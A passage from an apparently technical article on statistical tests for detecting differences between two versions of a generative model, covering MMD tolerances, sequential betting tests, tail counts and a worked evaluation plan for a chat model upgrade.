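The test needs many outputs to establish a small tolerance. For the 768-dimensional normal distribution used earlier, at the median bandwidth, a sample of 2,000 outputs has an MMD of about 0.014 from its source, and two such samples have an MMD of about 0.020 from each other. Adding both samples' distances from their sources to the distance between them gives about 0.048 even when the models are identical, so the test has little chance of establishing a smaller tolerance. Increasing the standard deviation of a quarter of the coordinates by 5% produces an MMD of only 0.005, and establishing a tolerance that small would take about 180,000 outputs per sample.

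A tolerance of 0.048 is also generous because, with a Gaussian kernel, a new version passes as equivalent if only 3% of its outputs have changed, however bad the changed ones are.

Liu and Gandy suggest setting the tolerance θ to the smallest value at which the test reaches a chosen power. That value shows what the sample can establish, which may be far from what users would accept. In *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) instead take the tolerance from a pair of distributions whose difference is already familiar. A team could use two past versions of its model that customers treated as interchangeable.

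Zhou and colleagues test the opposite assumption, that the distance is within the tolerance, and accept it if the test fails to reject it. This has the same weakness as before, since a test on a small sample will seldom reject. A permutation test doesn't work for either version, because the labels are no longer arbitrary once the models may differ.

A tolerance for MMD doesn't transfer easily between comparisons. In simulations that held the squared MMD at 0.005 with 50 outputs per sample, the p-values fell as the norms of the mean embeddings, μ and ν, rose. One correction, for a kernel with a maximum of 1, divides the squared MMD by 4 − ‖μ‖² − ‖ν‖². This divisor lies between 2 and 4, so the correction changes the ratio between two squared MMDs by at most a factor of two.

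### Separate questions, separate numbers

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski recommend that anyone who reports a kernel distance also state the sample size and the changes that the test detects at that size. They go further and split the evaluation into five questions:

| Question | Quantity | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Do the distributions differ? | p-value of a test chosen in advance, such as MMDAgg | a high p-value doesn't show equivalence, and a low one doesn't measure quality |
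| Do the averages differ? | distance between the mean embeddings | ignores spread |
| Do the covariances differ? | the covariance part of the FID formula, or a normalized difference | hard to estimate with fewer outputs than dimensions |
| Does the variety differ? | effective rank, compared with the reference | misses rotations and many missing kinds of output |
| Did the generator copy its training data? | a dedicated test against held-out training data | finding no copies doesn't prove there are none |

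Effective rank measures how widely the embeddings' variance is spread across directions. It is the exponential of the entropy of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues, scaled to sum to 1. If the variance is spread evenly over 100 directions, the effective rank is 100. If half of it moves into one direction and the other 99 share the rest equally, the effective rank falls to about 20, although the total variance is the same.

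Copying needs its own test because it lowers a kernel distance.

### Measuring the tails directly

The simplest way to detect a change in rare or extreme outputs is to count them. A team can record the share of responses longer than the old version's 99th percentile, the share that reach the length cap, and the number that a classifier marks as harmful. A permutation test works with any of these statistics. Counts are also easier to interpret than an MMD, since a reader can understand "2% of answers now hit the cap" without knowing about kernels or bandwidths.

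An evaluation should also count failed outputs. When Radzikowski and Modrzejewski sampled a music model at low temperature, some pieces fell into loops and never ended, and others were too degenerate for the software to convert. Neither kind reached the encoder, so every embedding-based score covered only the remaining pieces.

Precision and recall help detect missing kinds of output, since recall falls when the new version stops producing a kind that the old one produced. Both measures depend on the sample size and on how the analyst defines "close", so the useful baseline is their value for two samples from the old version. Chen lists density and coverage as refinements of the same idea. The analyst can also test all of these measures with the planted-change procedure.

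### Testing again and again

Suppose a team compares fresh samples every week at the 5% level. If the model never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Testing at 0.05/52 each week keeps the yearly chance below 5%, but the team must fix the number of tests in advance, and each test loses power and needs more than 1,000 shuffles.

Testing repeatedly as the sample grows causes a related problem. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) explains that a permutation test controls false alarms at a fixed sample size. Someone who tests after every hundred outputs and stops at the first rejection is more likely to get a false alarm, because each test adds another chance of one.

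Sequential tests allow this kind of checking. The monitor that Leshin and colleagues built combines p-values by turning them into e-values. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) works from the outputs themselves, and the idea is a gambling game:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Use the outputs seen so far to estimate a witness function f, scaled so that f(x) − f(y) always lies between −1 and 1.
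3. Draw a new output x from one model and y from the other, and multiply the wealth by 1 + λ(f(x) − f(y)), where λ is a stake between 0 and 1 chosen beforehand.
4. Declare a difference if the wealth reaches 20. Otherwise return to step 2.

If the models are the same, the payoff f(x) − f(y) averages zero whatever f is, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long the game lasts. If the models differ and f captures the difference, the wealth tends to grow exponentially. If the payoff averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best stake is about 0.4, and the wealth reaches 20 after roughly 150 pairs, not counting the pairs needed to learn f.

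The test needs a bounded kernel, since otherwise a single extreme output could make the wealth negative. Like other tests with bounded kernels, it is therefore weak at detecting differences in rare outputs. Successive pairs should also be independent. *Sequential Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (2024), which adapts the method to a related distance, suggests keeping only one of every several samples when neighbouring samples are correlated.

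Whichever method a team uses, a fixed baseline like the one in Leshin and colleagues' monitor lets slow drift add up until the test detects it.

### A worked plan

The following plan is an illustration. A company wants to replace the old version of its chat model with a new one, and its team collects three sets of answers:

- The old version answers 10,000 prompts chosen at random from last month's requests, twice each. The new version answers 2,000 other prompts chosen the same way, once each.
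- Both versions answer another 100 prompts 20 times each.
- The new version answers 3,000 prompts written to provoke harmful responses.

The team runs four tests at the 1% level, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 4%.

1. MMDAgg compares the embeddings of 2,000 old and 2,000 new answers, using 20 kernels and 1,999 shuffles in each round.
2. For each of the 100 repeated prompts, the team computes the average distance between the embeddings of a version's 20 answers. If the difference between versions varies across prompts by about 10% of the typical distance, the test has 80% power to detect a 3% fall in variety.
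3. The team counts new answers longer than the old version's 99th percentile. It expects 20 in 2,000, and has about 80% power if the true share has doubled.
4. A classifier sorts the answers into ten kinds, and the team compares the share of each kind at the 0.1% level. If a kind has fallen from 5% of answers to 2.5%, the power is about 98%.

Before looking at the new version's results, the team plants changes in samples of 2,000 old answers and runs MMDAgg 50 times for each. At the speeds given above, a test of this size takes about a minute, so the 250 runs take around four hours. The counts here are invented:

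| Planted change | Detected by MMDAgg |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 50 |
| A smaller model writes 10% of the answers | 50 of 50 |
| Of two answers to each prompt, keep the one closer to the average embedding | 47 of 50 |
| Half of a kind that makes up 5% of answers is missing | 4 of 50 |
| An extra 1% of answers run to the length cap | 1 of 50 |

MMDAgg misses the last two changes, so the plan includes the counts of kinds and of long answers. The result for the smaller model doesn't extend to smaller shares. Halving the share halves the MMD and quadruples the sample needed to detect it, so the team would have to plant shares of 5% and 2% separately.

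If none of the four tests rejects and the classifier finds no harmful responses, the team can say that it found no difference on requests like last month's, and that MMDAgg had at least 85% power to detect either the planted loss of variety or a smaller model writing a tenth of the answers. It can also report the calculated power of the other three tests. If the classifier recognizes harmful responses reliably, the team can use the rule of three to say with 95% confidence that the harmful response rate is below 0.1% on prompts like the 3,000 it tried. It can't say that the two versions are the same, or that they would agree on kinds of request that nobody made last month.
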